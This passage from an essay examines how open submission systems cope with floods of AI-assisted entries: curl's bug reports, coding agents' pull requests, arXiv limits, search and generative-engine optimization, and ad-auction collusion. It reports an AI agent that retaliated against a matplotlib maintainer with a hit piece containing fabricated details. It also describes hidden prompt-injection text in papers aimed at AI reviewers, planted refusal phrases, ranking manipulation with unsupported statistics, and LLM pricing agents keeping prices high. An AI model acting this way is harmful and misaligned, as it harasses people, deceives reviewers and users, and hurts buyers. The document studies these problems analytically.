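The drop didn't last, but the later reports were much better. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. In May, Willison (2026) quoted him as saying that curl was getting more than one report a day. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although all of the hundreds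 of recent reports had involved AI.

Ending the bounty probably wasn't the main reason the reports improved, though it may have driven away people who wanted quick money. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which better AI tools would explain across all these projects.

These submissions have value. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes a press report that Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports in January. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 found over 500 previously unknown flaws in open source libraries during initial testing. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, replied to Stenberg that some of the bugs in recent reports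 were over ten years old, and expected fewer reports once projects had worked through this backlog.

For now, though, good reports take up more of the team's time than false ones did, because a plausible claim needs a proper investigation. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, recorded that curl received about 10 reports a day for several days in October. If each took six hours, that would be 60 hours of work a day, or more than eight for each member of a team of seven.

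Reports also tend to be exaggerated. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that curl had asked to check its code, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the curl team judged that 5 were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and 3 were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

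Of the 45 reports, 41 found something real, but only 5 qualified as vulnerabilities, the label that gives a report priority. That number is low partly because curl raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. In the selection model, the label corresponds to persuasiveness, and applying it to lesser problems takes reviewers' time from more serious reports.

The curl team can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because reporters can appeal to the program that assigns official vulnerability numbers, and somebody else will then issue one. Since October 26, the team has therefore handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledges that this gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix.

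### How often maintainers accept agents' code

The best evidence on pull requests comes from AIDev, Li, Zhang and Hassan's (2026) dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 from 2,807 fairly popular projects. They usually count merged pull requests as accepted and those closed without merging as rejected, and leave out those still open, as *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) does.

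Acceptance rates vary widely between agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports an average of 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub Copilot. Changes to documentation were accepted more often than changes to what a program does.

The rates vary just as much with the choice of pull requests. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives Copilot a rate of 68% from the same dataset, counting only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with permissive licenses. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) looked only at bug fixes and found that maintainers had rejected 46% of 3,225 attempts by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude.

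Many of these pull requests were invited. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that Copilot works on tasks that maintainers assign to it, so spam from strangers can't account for its low acceptance rate. Equally skilled agents would still have different acceptance rates if they received different kinds of tasks.

A fair comparison between agents and people has to control for more factors. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes an earlier version of the dataset that included 6,628 human pull requests from the same popular projects, which controls for the project's standards but not for the submitter or the difficulty of the task. Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests from the same authors in the same projects. According to a summary in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), maintainers merged those made with Claude Code less often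 than the human ones. The author's reputation can't explain that gap, but developers may give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

The same summary contains some evidence of crowding. Ehsani and colleagues examined rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that the main reasons for rejection were abandonment by reviewers, duplication of other work, and failed automatic tests. Abandonment is weak evidence of the code's quality. In another analysis, which covered only rejected pull requests with review comments, the most common problem was code that didn't work properly.

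All these rates are for old agents. The Copilot data in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* cover 11 weeks of activity starting on May 19, 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

### An agent that attacked its reviewer

The plotting library matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month, requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for every new contribution. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make the library faster, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched the internet for personal information about him and presented made-up details as fact. The agent later apologized.

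The maintainers had set this task aside to help new programmers learn. Shambaugh had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to write the code himself. He adds that the maintainers later decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worth merging, so they would have rejected the agent's code on technical grounds too.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. According to Shambaugh's account of the operator's statement, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, the operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes and blog about its work. The operator had set it up with OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator also left it running for six days after the attack.

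It is still uncertain whether the operator ordered the attack. The operator denied ordering it or reading the post before it went online. The agent's activity log partly supports this. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. No person could have controlled it throughout, but a single instruction would have been enough to start the attack, and the operator's messages to the agent are not public.

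The version of the agent's personality file that the operator published included instructions not to back down and not to be an asshole, and described the agent as a programming god. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh, who was well informed but was also the target of the attack, estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post while pretending to be an AI.

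The attack didn't get the code merged, but it hurt the reviewer's reputation somewhat. The reviewer, Shambaugh, spent hours that day writing a public reply. He estimated, without counting systematically, that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's post instead of reading his account.

Unlike persuasion, this kind of pressure makes rejecting an entry more burdensome without changing the reviewer's opinion of it. A maintainer who expects an hour of trouble after each rejection has a reason to merge a doubtful change, or to give up reviewing.

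### arXiv's limit and hidden instructions

The preprint server arXiv relies on volunteer moderators to check papers before they appear. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

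The limit applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so a large group can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Five coauthors could submit ten papers a month between them. The limit also doesn't prevent large numbers of people from each submitting one thin paper.

Some authors attack the review process more directly by hiding instructions in a paper. Human readers can't see the text, but software that extracts the words will pick it up. If a reviewer asks an AI model to assess the file, the model may follow the hidden request for a favorable review. Such an author is an adversarial entrant whose hidden text persuades only machines. Reviewers can guard against this by removing any text that doesn't show on the page and by reading the paper themselves.

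Planted text can also keep an AI model from reading at all. When Shambaugh asked chatbots to research the matplotlib dispute, they often stopped partway. He attributed this to their safety filters, but two commenters on his blog said it happened because people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a phrase that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue.

### What each remedy costs honest newcomers

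The earlier example had 10 good and 90 bad submissions a day and time to review 20. To compare remedies, suppose that established contributors send five of the good submissions, newcomers send the other five, one each, and nine spammers send ten bad ones each.

| Remedy | Good submissions found | Chance that reviewers read a newcomer's good submission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 | 20% |
| Two submissions per account | 7.1 | 71% |
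| The same, but each spammer opens five accounts | 2.0 | 20% |
| Established contributors first | 5.8 | 16% |
| Reject whatever declares AI use (half of good and bad alike) | 2.0 | 40% without AI, 0% with it |
| Automated screen that passes 90% of good and 20% of bad | 6.7 | 67% |
| Closed to newcomers | 5.0 | 0% |

Of the remedies, limits burden newcomers least, because newcomers rarely have many submissions at once. In October curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI. arXiv's limit is somewhat harsher because it also counts rejected papers, as Avasthi (2026) notes. Avasthi mainly objects that arXiv now restricts the pace of science to what its moderators have time to handle, which mostly affects researchers who work unusually fast. Limits work only if extra accounts are hard to get.

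Prioritizing submissions by reputation does newcomers little harm in the example because established contributors use only a quarter of the reviewers' time. If established contributors sent 20 submissions a day, reviewers would have no time left for newcomers. Community Notes ties quotas to past approval but gives new AI writers a small allowance. Stenberg expects that curl may have to consider how reporters have behaved in other projects too, which would help people new to curl but not those new to open source.

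Disclosure rules can penalize people who are honest about using AI. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent, and Shambaugh told Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that he was lucky it did. If maintainers reject submissions that declare AI use, the next operator will not disclose it. curl instead asks people to explain their reports briefly in their own words. This takes an honest reporter a few minutes, or longer if they struggle to write in English, and saves the maintainers from reading hundreds of lines of AI text.

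Automated screening treats newcomers well on average, but the one in ten good submissions that it rejects may never reach a human. Entrants can also get past the screen with hidden instructions or by trial and error. If all 90 bad submissions got through, reviewers would find 1.8 good ones, fewer than with no screen. Submission fees and deposits would also deter mass submissions, but they are hardest on newcomers with little money.

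Some organizers have stopped accepting some or all submissions. Geerling reports in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that GitHub now lets projects turn off pull requests entirely. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and give them time to write a policy. A short pause mainly delays honest authors, but a project that stays closed also loses future maintainers, the people for whom matplotlib had reserved the task that MJ Rathbun took.

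## Search ranking and optimization by publishers

Web search is a long-running open submission competition. Anyone can publish a page, a search engine ranks the pages for each query, and the publishers near the top get most of the visitors. The web is too large for people to look over every submission, as GitHub maintainers can, so an algorithm tuned to human judgments stands in for human approval. According to *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann et al., 2024), the usefulness of search results is in practice judged by clicks and by outside annotators' ratings of whether a page is on topic.

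Clicks and annotators' relevance ratings can both miss quality. People click before they have read the page, and an annotator can confirm that a page is about headphones without learning whether its author has tried any.

Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing a page so that it ranks higher in search results. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80% of web pages use it in some form. Much of it is harmless, since a clear title, for example, also helps readers. But Bevendorff and colleagues also cite a user study of medical websites in which people saw less expertise in the more heavily optimized pages.

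### Keywords, links and mass production

The oldest signal is how often a page contains the words of the query, and publishers exploited it by repeating those words. Under a plain count, a page with "cheap flights" 50 times scores ten times as high as a page with it five times. Newer formulas give each repetition less weight than the last. In BM25, a standard one, n occurrences of a word score 2.2n/(n + 1.2) points under a common setting, ignoring page length, so 50 occurrences score only 21% higher than five. Google also bans "keyword stuffing" in its spam policies and may lower the rank of a site that does it or remove the site from its results.

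Links from other sites were harder to fake, because a publisher doesn't control what others link to, so search engines counted them as a kind of vote. Publishers began to buy links, trade them, and use automated programs to post them in forum comments. Google accepts paid links as a normal part of advertising if the site labels them in its code as "sponsored" or "nofollow", which stops them from passing on ranking credit.

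Publishers can mass-produce pages to cover many different queries, such as a page for every product anyone might search for. These pages face little competition on rare queries. Some publishers also take advantage of a reputation that another site has built, by buying an abandoned domain that other sites still link to or by paying a respected site to host their pages.

In March 2024, Google (2024) introduced three policies against these tactics, covering mass-produced content, expired domains and the abuse of another site's reputation. The policy on mass production applies whether or not the publisher used AI. The test is whether the pages were made mainly to manipulate rankings and whether they add value for users. This makes the rule harder to evade than a ban on AI text, but purpose and value are also harder for software to detect than a repeated word.

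Human reviewers decide some of these cases. Google normally presumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its site, which is why it is worth paying to publish on a site with a good reputation. If a reviewer finds that a section exists mainly to exploit that presumption, Google can demote the section. For users in the European Economic Area, however, Google may only rank it separately from the rest of the site, on its own merits.

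### How long the responses last

Bevendorff and colleagues followed the contest between search engines and publishers for a year. They ran 7,392 searches, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did a first round in August 2022 and repeated it about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. Their baseline was ChatNoir, a simple research search engine that no publisher has a reason to target.

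The researchers counted affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader clicks or buys. The last column of the table is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that are reviews | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 0.54 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 0.69 |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 0.71 |
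| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 0.46 |
| A large sample of popular web pages | 2.35% | 7% | 0.34 |

Google's results contain more affiliate pages than the baseline's largely because they contain more reviews, which the searches were meant to find. The ratio of affiliate pages to reviews is a rough measure, since other pages can carry affiliate links, but it suggests that Bing and DuckDuckGo had a bigger problem than Google. Spam sites made up 23% of the most frequent domains in Bing's results and 31% in DuckDuckGo's, compared with 9% in Google's.

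Pages near the top also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text. The correlation between rank and affiliate links was −0.99, but it is based on averages for 20 positions, each taken over a huge number of pages, so it is weak evidence about any single page.

Google changed its ranking system substantially eleven times during the study. Several spam sites disappeared within two weeks of an update, and the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages dropped, but it gradually rose again between updates. New sites replaced the old ones. The most common newcomers among the top 30 were magazines, some of which had added a low-quality review section to a respectable site. Google's 2024 policy on site reputation covers that tactic only if a third party supplies the reviews.

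Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that, by the end of the study, Google's results had improved somewhat on affiliate spam and Bing's had improved a great deal from a worse start. But the pages in all three search engines' results had come to use a less varied vocabulary. They treat this as a sign of lower quality, though a clear comparison of ten kettles would also repeat many words. They did not check whether the recommended products were good.

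The study ended before the 2024 policies and before AI text became common on the web. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, includes a more recent figure. In one of those studies, a detector classified about 16% of 19,154 source pages as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, so this share is an estimate. It also doesn't measure the pages' quality, because an AI-written page can be accurate.

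### Ranking competitions in the laboratory

Researchers can't separate a publisher's edits from everything else that changes on the real web, so the information scientist Oren Kurland, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz and their colleagues at the Technion in Israel have run small competitions. *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for these competitions, describes the usual design. Each player starts with a given document and a query. In each round, the players revise their documents and a ranking function orders them. The players then see the ranking and can read their rivals' documents.

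Publishers competing for search rankings tend to copy the documents that win. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) began this line of work and found this copying both in theory and in an experiment. *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) found it again when publishers competed for several queries about the same information need. The tendency was somewhat weaker when the publishers could use generative AI.

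Copying is sensible for a publisher that doesn't know the ranking function. Suppose the winner uses the query's words in 4% of its text and a losing page uses them in 7%. The ideal share could be 4%, 3% or 1%, and the loser can't tell which. By copying the 4%, the loser at least matches a page known to do well. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) describes a formal version in which copying past winners minimizes a publisher's worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between its result and the best it could have achieved.

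Language models can now play these games at a much larger scale. *RLRF* (2025) simulated 450 games of 30 rounds with five AI agents each, or 67,500 document versions, then used the resulting rankings to train an agent to rank higher. The trained agent beat untrained ones, even when built on Mistral, the weakest of the language models in an initial comparison. It also made larger changes to its documents from round to round than they did.

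These competitions provide more evidence about variety than about quality. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the research considers only edits that don't make a document worse. Real publishers can also make edits that lower a document's quality.

Variety matters to users because a query can mean several things. Suppose 60% of people who search for "mercury" want the planet and 40% want the metal. An engine that ranks by probable relevance always puts a planet page first. If publishers benefit only from ranking first, three competing publishers will all write about the planet, and people who want the metal will find nothing in the results. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes the loss of variety as a weakness of this standard ranking principle.

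Now suppose that if a metal page exists, the engine puts it first 40% of the time. A publisher who switches to the metal gets 40% of the first places instead of a third, so one publisher will switch. Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that random variation of this general kind can sometimes leave users better off. In the example, the variation helps if people are willing to scroll, because the first result alone now suits 52% of them instead of 60%.

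### When the revisions stop

A ranking game is stable, or in Nash equilibrium, if no publisher can gain by changing only its own page. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the ranking rule. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024) illustrates this with a simple model in which each publisher has one page and divides its text among several queries. A publisher's payoff is the number of queries for which its page ranks first.

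In this example, two publishers compete for three queries, and the page with more text about a query wins it. The table shows what happens if the publishers take turns revising their pages.

| Step | Who revises | New division of the text | Rival's page | Queries won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B | 30 / 35 / 35 | 40 / 30 / 30 | Second and third |
| 2 | A | 35 / 40 / 25 | 30 / 35 / 35 | First and second |
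| 3 | B | 40 / 30 / 30 | 35 / 40 / 25 | First and third |

After three steps, B has the page that A started with, and the cycle can begin again. No other pair of pages would be stable either. A publisher can always take a little text from one query and spread it over the other two, and so win two of the three. But the publishers can't both win two queries at once, so at least one always has a reason to revise.

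The engine can end the cycle by limiting what it rewards. If the score for a query peaks when a third of the page covers it, both publishers will devote a third to each query. Neither can do better, and their pages will be identical. The engine can also add a page of its own, which is the approach in the paper that uses this model. In the example, a page devoted entirely to the first query would win it, leaving the publishers to share the other two. Each could then split its text evenly between them, and neither could gain by changing.

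Engines can also rank for variety directly, so that a page about the price of a phone scores lower if the pages above it already cover the price. Reinman and colleagues analyzed two common methods and proved that they do not always lead to a stable outcome. More variety in the results tends to mean less stability, because a publisher's best page then depends on the pages ranked above it. The researchers also designed rules for variety that always have a stable outcome. Their proofs assume that publishers know the ranking rule, which they don't on the real web.

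### Secrecy as a defense

Search companies publish what they forbid but keep secret how they weigh the signals they reward. In the models above, this secrecy leads publishers to copy the previous winner instead of exploiting the ranking rule. Copying helps users if the winner deserved its rank, but if the winner used a trick, other publishers adopt the trick too.

Even when a search engine keeps its ranking rule secret, publishers can learn about it by editing their pages and watching how the rankings change. Google tries to limit this by banning automated searches that check a page's rank. Larger publishers can learn more. Suppose an edit raises a page by one place on average, while ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of three places. A publisher who edits 72 pages and leaves 72 others alone can detect the gain, since the difference between the groups has a standard error of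 half a place. A publisher with one page would need 72 independent observations before the edit and 72 after it, and by then the engine may have changed the rule.

Secrecy about ranking therefore protects best against small publishers, who do the least damage. Private testing on Chatbot Arena favors large developers for a similar reason. Secrecy also hurts honest publishers, who can't find out why their pages dropped in the rankings.

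### Getting into AI-written answers

Many people now read a language model's answer, drawn from several web pages, instead of a list of links. Publishers compete for a place in these answers. In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named this practice generative engine optimization and reported that it could raise a page's visibility by up to 40%.

*GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of them, and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to words near the beginning. Martinez explains that the 40% increase comes mainly from adding quotations, which raised the page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%. Since the five shares add up to 100%, the other four pages lost an average of about two percentage points each. If all five publishers had added quotations, the average gain would have been zero. Repeating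 keywords, an old search optimization technique, reduced the page's share to 17.7%.

The page was already among the five that the model read, so the experiment can't show that rewriting gets a page into the answer in the first place. Later studies tested more of the process.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether various methods of rewriting a page made a language model's answer cite it earlier, using six kinds of content, from shopping to news. Only 3 of 54 combinations of method and content brought a significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For retail products, the best method moved a page up 0.36 places in the citation order, while putting the unchanged page first in the list that the model read moved it up 2.77. The gains also shrank as more of the competing pages used the same method.

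Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete search system with 171,003 pages for *SAGEO Arena*. On average, rewriting the main text reduced a page's chance of being among the first 20 candidates by 9% and its chance of a citation by 6%. Some rewrites replaced ordinary words with rare ones that people don't search for, such as "alimentary routines" for "eating". The setup exaggerates the harm somewhat because the researchers chose pages that had already reached the final top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out but never bring one in. The chance of being among the first 20 candidates also fell by only about 2% when the search method compared meanings instead of words.

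In the same experiment, rankings depended heavily on the judge. Three language models rewrote the same pages, and Meta's Llama 3.3 produced short texts full of keywords. Its version ranked highest of the three in 42.2% of cases at the first stage, which matches words, but in only 7.0% at the last stage, where a language model writes the answer. Many of its texts contained words from the question without answering it.

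*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found much larger effects with current models. The researchers invented 80 brands and put six versions of each product online. The versions had identical specifications and differed only in description, reviews and, in some tests, very slightly in price. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then ranked the six. A version rewritten with a method called CORE came first for 66% to 76% of the brands, compared with 17% by chance. The original came first for at most 10%. Because the products were the same, nearly all of this advantage counts as persuasiveness in the selection model.

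CORE adds text to a page by trial and error, checking the page's ranking and revising the text until the page ranks higher. In this experiment, unlike the other methods, it had also been through practice runs on ChatGPT's own rankings. Three of the study's six authors had helped to develop CORE. The engines also received the pages' addresses, so the study again tested how they rank pages, not whether they would find them.

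CORE's results were less consistent than its main figures suggest, varying with both link order and the model used. With equal prices and links in random order, Gemini ranked CORE's version first for 82.5% of brands. With two fixed orders, that share fell to 23.8% and 28.8%. Position can't easily explain the drop, because CORE's link came last in one of these orders and first in the other. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the texts directly, ranked CORE's version last on average and most often preferred the original.

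Some methods win attention with false claims. One of the five methods in the study adds statistics, and all 80 of its descriptions contained numbers that the specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". *E-GEO* (2025) reports a simple countermeasure for shopping searches. When the ranking model's instructions included a clause about questionable content, open manipulation hurt a product's ranking, and methods that learned from the rankings began to produce more ordinary prose. Google now treats attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam.

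There is little evidence that these practices bring visitors. Martinez describes a website whose total visits from ChatGPT rose by a factor of 5.7 after it optimized some of its pages. But visits to the unoptimized pages also rose, by a factor of 3.5, as ChatGPT grew. In an analysis that controlled for this growth, the estimated effect of the optimization was a factor of 1.82, though a more cautious test couldn't rule out chance.

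### Where people judge the entries themselves

Copying also happens in arenas with human judges, because entrants can usually see what won. For example, X trained its own note writer on notes that people had found helpful. As entries grow alike, their quality and persuasiveness vary less, but the noise in the votes stays the same. Luck then decides more of the ranking, which increases the advantage of submitting many entries.

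Arena publishes its formula and X publishes its code, but neither could publish the tastes of the people who vote. Entrants have to discover these by experiment, much as publishers do with a search engine's ranking rule. A search company can replace a rule that is being exploited, but an arena can't change its voters' tastes overnight. It can only correct for a bias it has measured or recruit different judges.

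The number of queries matters even more. A publisher can put up 10,000 pages at little cost and make its money from the few that rank well on searches nobody at Google has ever looked at. A chatbot on Arena has a single rank based on thousands of votes, so a trick has to work on most visitors to be worth much. Community Notes is closer to search, because every post is a separate contest and a writer can choose the easy ones, but it has quotas that limit the number of submissions, which the open web can't do.

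Human judges can also learn without anyone reprogramming them. A ranking algorithm makes the same mistake on every query until engineers fix it, and then all the pages that exploited it fall at once. People learn to see through a trick one at a time, while new judges who haven't seen it keep arriving. If each voter casts ten votes before leaving and needs to see a trick five times to recognize it, half of all votes come from people who fall for it. Judges who stay longer do better if they find out they were fooled. Voters who pick a confident false answer may never find out, unlike someone who trusts a misleading review and ends up with a bad kettle.

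## Advertising auctions and the price of attention

Publishers pay nothing for a place in a search engine's ordinary results, but search engines also sell places on the same page. Almost anyone can submit an ad, and the search engine uses an auction to choose which ads people see.

### How an auction sets the price

An advertiser on a search engine typically bids an amount per click and pays only when someone clicks. A high bid is worth little to the platform if nobody clicks, so the platform multiplies each bid by the ad's predicted click rate to estimate roughly what it would earn from showing the ad once.

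Suppose advertiser A bids $2 and the platform predicts that 5% of viewers will click. A's score is 2 × 0.05, or 0.10. B bids $4, but its predicted click rate is only 2%, so its score is 0.08. A wins with half of B's bid. It pays the lowest price that keeps it ahead of B, which is 0.08/0.05, or $1.60 a click. If 1,000 people see the ad, A gets 50 clicks and the platform earns $80.

The runner-up's score determines this price, so A has no reason to bid less than a click is worth to it. A lower bid wouldn't reduce the price, but it could lose A the place. This is exactly true only when one place is for sale.

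According to Google's *About Ad Rank*, its actual formula combines the bid with the expected click rate, the ad's relevance and the quality of the page that opens after a click. Google recalculates the score for every search. According to Google's *The ad auction*, the company removes ads that miss its minimum quality standards before ordering the rest.

### One agency behind several bids

A's price depends on B's bid, so A gains if B bids less. Suppose one marketing agency manages both accounts and lowers B's bid to $1.50. B's score drops to 0.03, and A now pays $0.60 a click. B loses nothing, because it wasn't going to win anyway. The platform's income from 1,000 views falls from $80 to $30. An independent third advertiser with a score of 0.07 would limit the damage, because A would still pay $1.40 a click.

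This is collusion, but it works differently from vote rigging on Chatbot Arena because the agency only lowers the price A pays for attention it would have won anyway.

Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, showed that an agency can gain even when its clients aren't next to each other in the ranking. In their example, five advertisers compete for four ad slots that bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks, and each winner pays the next bid below its own. One agency bids on behalf of the first and third advertisers.

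| Advertiser | Value of a click | Bid without the agency | Bid with the agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (agency) | 5 | Above 3.15 | Above 2.90 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.15 | 2.90 |
| 3 (agency) | 3 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Platform's revenue | | 96 | 86 |

The agency lowers advertiser 3's bid by 0.50. At first this helps only advertiser 2, an outsider, which saves 5 on its 10 clicks. But second place is now a better deal, so advertiser 2 has less reason to compete for first and lowers its bid to 2.90, the price at which it would earn 22 in either place. Advertiser 1 then saves 5 on its 20 clicks, so the agency's profit comes entirely from the outsider's reaction.

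The platform would struggle to notice, because advertiser 3 bids exactly as an honest advertiser would if a click were worth 2 to it. Decarolis and colleagues also found that an agency that doesn't worry about detection can reduce revenue further and even put ads in the wrong order.

That analysis is theoretical, but there is evidence from real auctions. In *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023) developed a test for coordinated bids and applied it to data from a major search engine. They detected coordination in 55% of cases of delegated bidding and estimated that it cost the search engine 5.3% to 10.4% of its revenue.

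In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021) used nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions to study mergers between agencies. They estimated that the average rise in concentration from these mergers reduced Google's revenue by about 11%. An American Economic Association article on the study notes that the estimate ignores how platforms might recover the revenue, such as by offering bidding software directly to advertisers. A platform that did this would be bidding in its own auction, much as X's owner writes notes for its own competition.

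### Bidding software that learns to bid low

Bids can also fall even when bidders don't share an agency. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) let two simple Q-learning programs bid against each other for an item worth 1 to both. Each program kept a running estimate of what every possible bid would earn, usually made the bid with the highest estimate, and occasionally tried another. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run.

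The seller earned an average of 0.95 per auction when the winner paid the loser's bid (a second-price auction), but only 0.24 when the winner paid its own bid (a first-price auction).

To see why, suppose both programs bid 0.30 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One of them tries 0.40, wins every time and earns 0.60. The other stops winning, experiments, and eventually bids 0.40 too. Each now earns only 0.30, and their old estimates for the lower bid still look better, so both drift back down. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so bids don't drift back down.

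These programs kept no record of each other's moves and couldn't plan a punishment, so the low bids didn't come from threats. Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price bids rose close to the competitive level when the seller revealed the lowest bid that would have won. With that information, a program can calculate what all its other bids would have earned. If 0.30 would have lost to 0.40, for example, the program sharply lowers its estimate for 0.30. Google began giving bidders the same information in 2019, when it switched its display-ad auctions to the first-price format.

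In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) disputes how general the result is. In the March 2026 version, which varies many conditions at once, the payment rule made almost no difference when Q-learning programs bid for an item of constant value. The number of bidders mattered much more. The payment rule's effect is averaged over many settings, so it could still be large in the one Banchio and Skrzypacz chose.

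Rawat's more serious challenge is that large ad platforms mostly use pacing programs, which spread a fixed budget over many auctions. With these programs, first-price auctions earned the seller more than second-price ones. Pacing programs also bid less than an item is worth, to save money for later auctions. This can look like collusion in the data, and a platform that mistook it for collusion might switch to second-price auctions and earn less.

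### Language models that keep prices high

Q-learning needs many trials, but language models can start with what they learned about business in training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They told each copy to maximize long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or explain how demand worked. The models could communicate only through their prices. Each saw the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round.

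In this market, the competitive price was 1.47, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by charging a different price. A monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. The models settled above the competitive price, and small changes in their instructions affected how far above. When the instructions included a statement that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was 1.69. When they instead included a repeated warning not to undermine profitability, prices were higher and profits came close to the monopoly level.

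The models often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether this affected their behavior, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, so the written plans were partly responsible for the high prices.

GPT-5.2, a newer model, did the same when the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In a smaller first-price auction test with GPT-4, profits depended heavily on the wording the bidders were given. Bidders told that lower bids mean lower payments kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit, while those told that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%.

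However, collusion is easier between two similar sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number and mix of sellers, using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| One model with less market data than the other | 7% |
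| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

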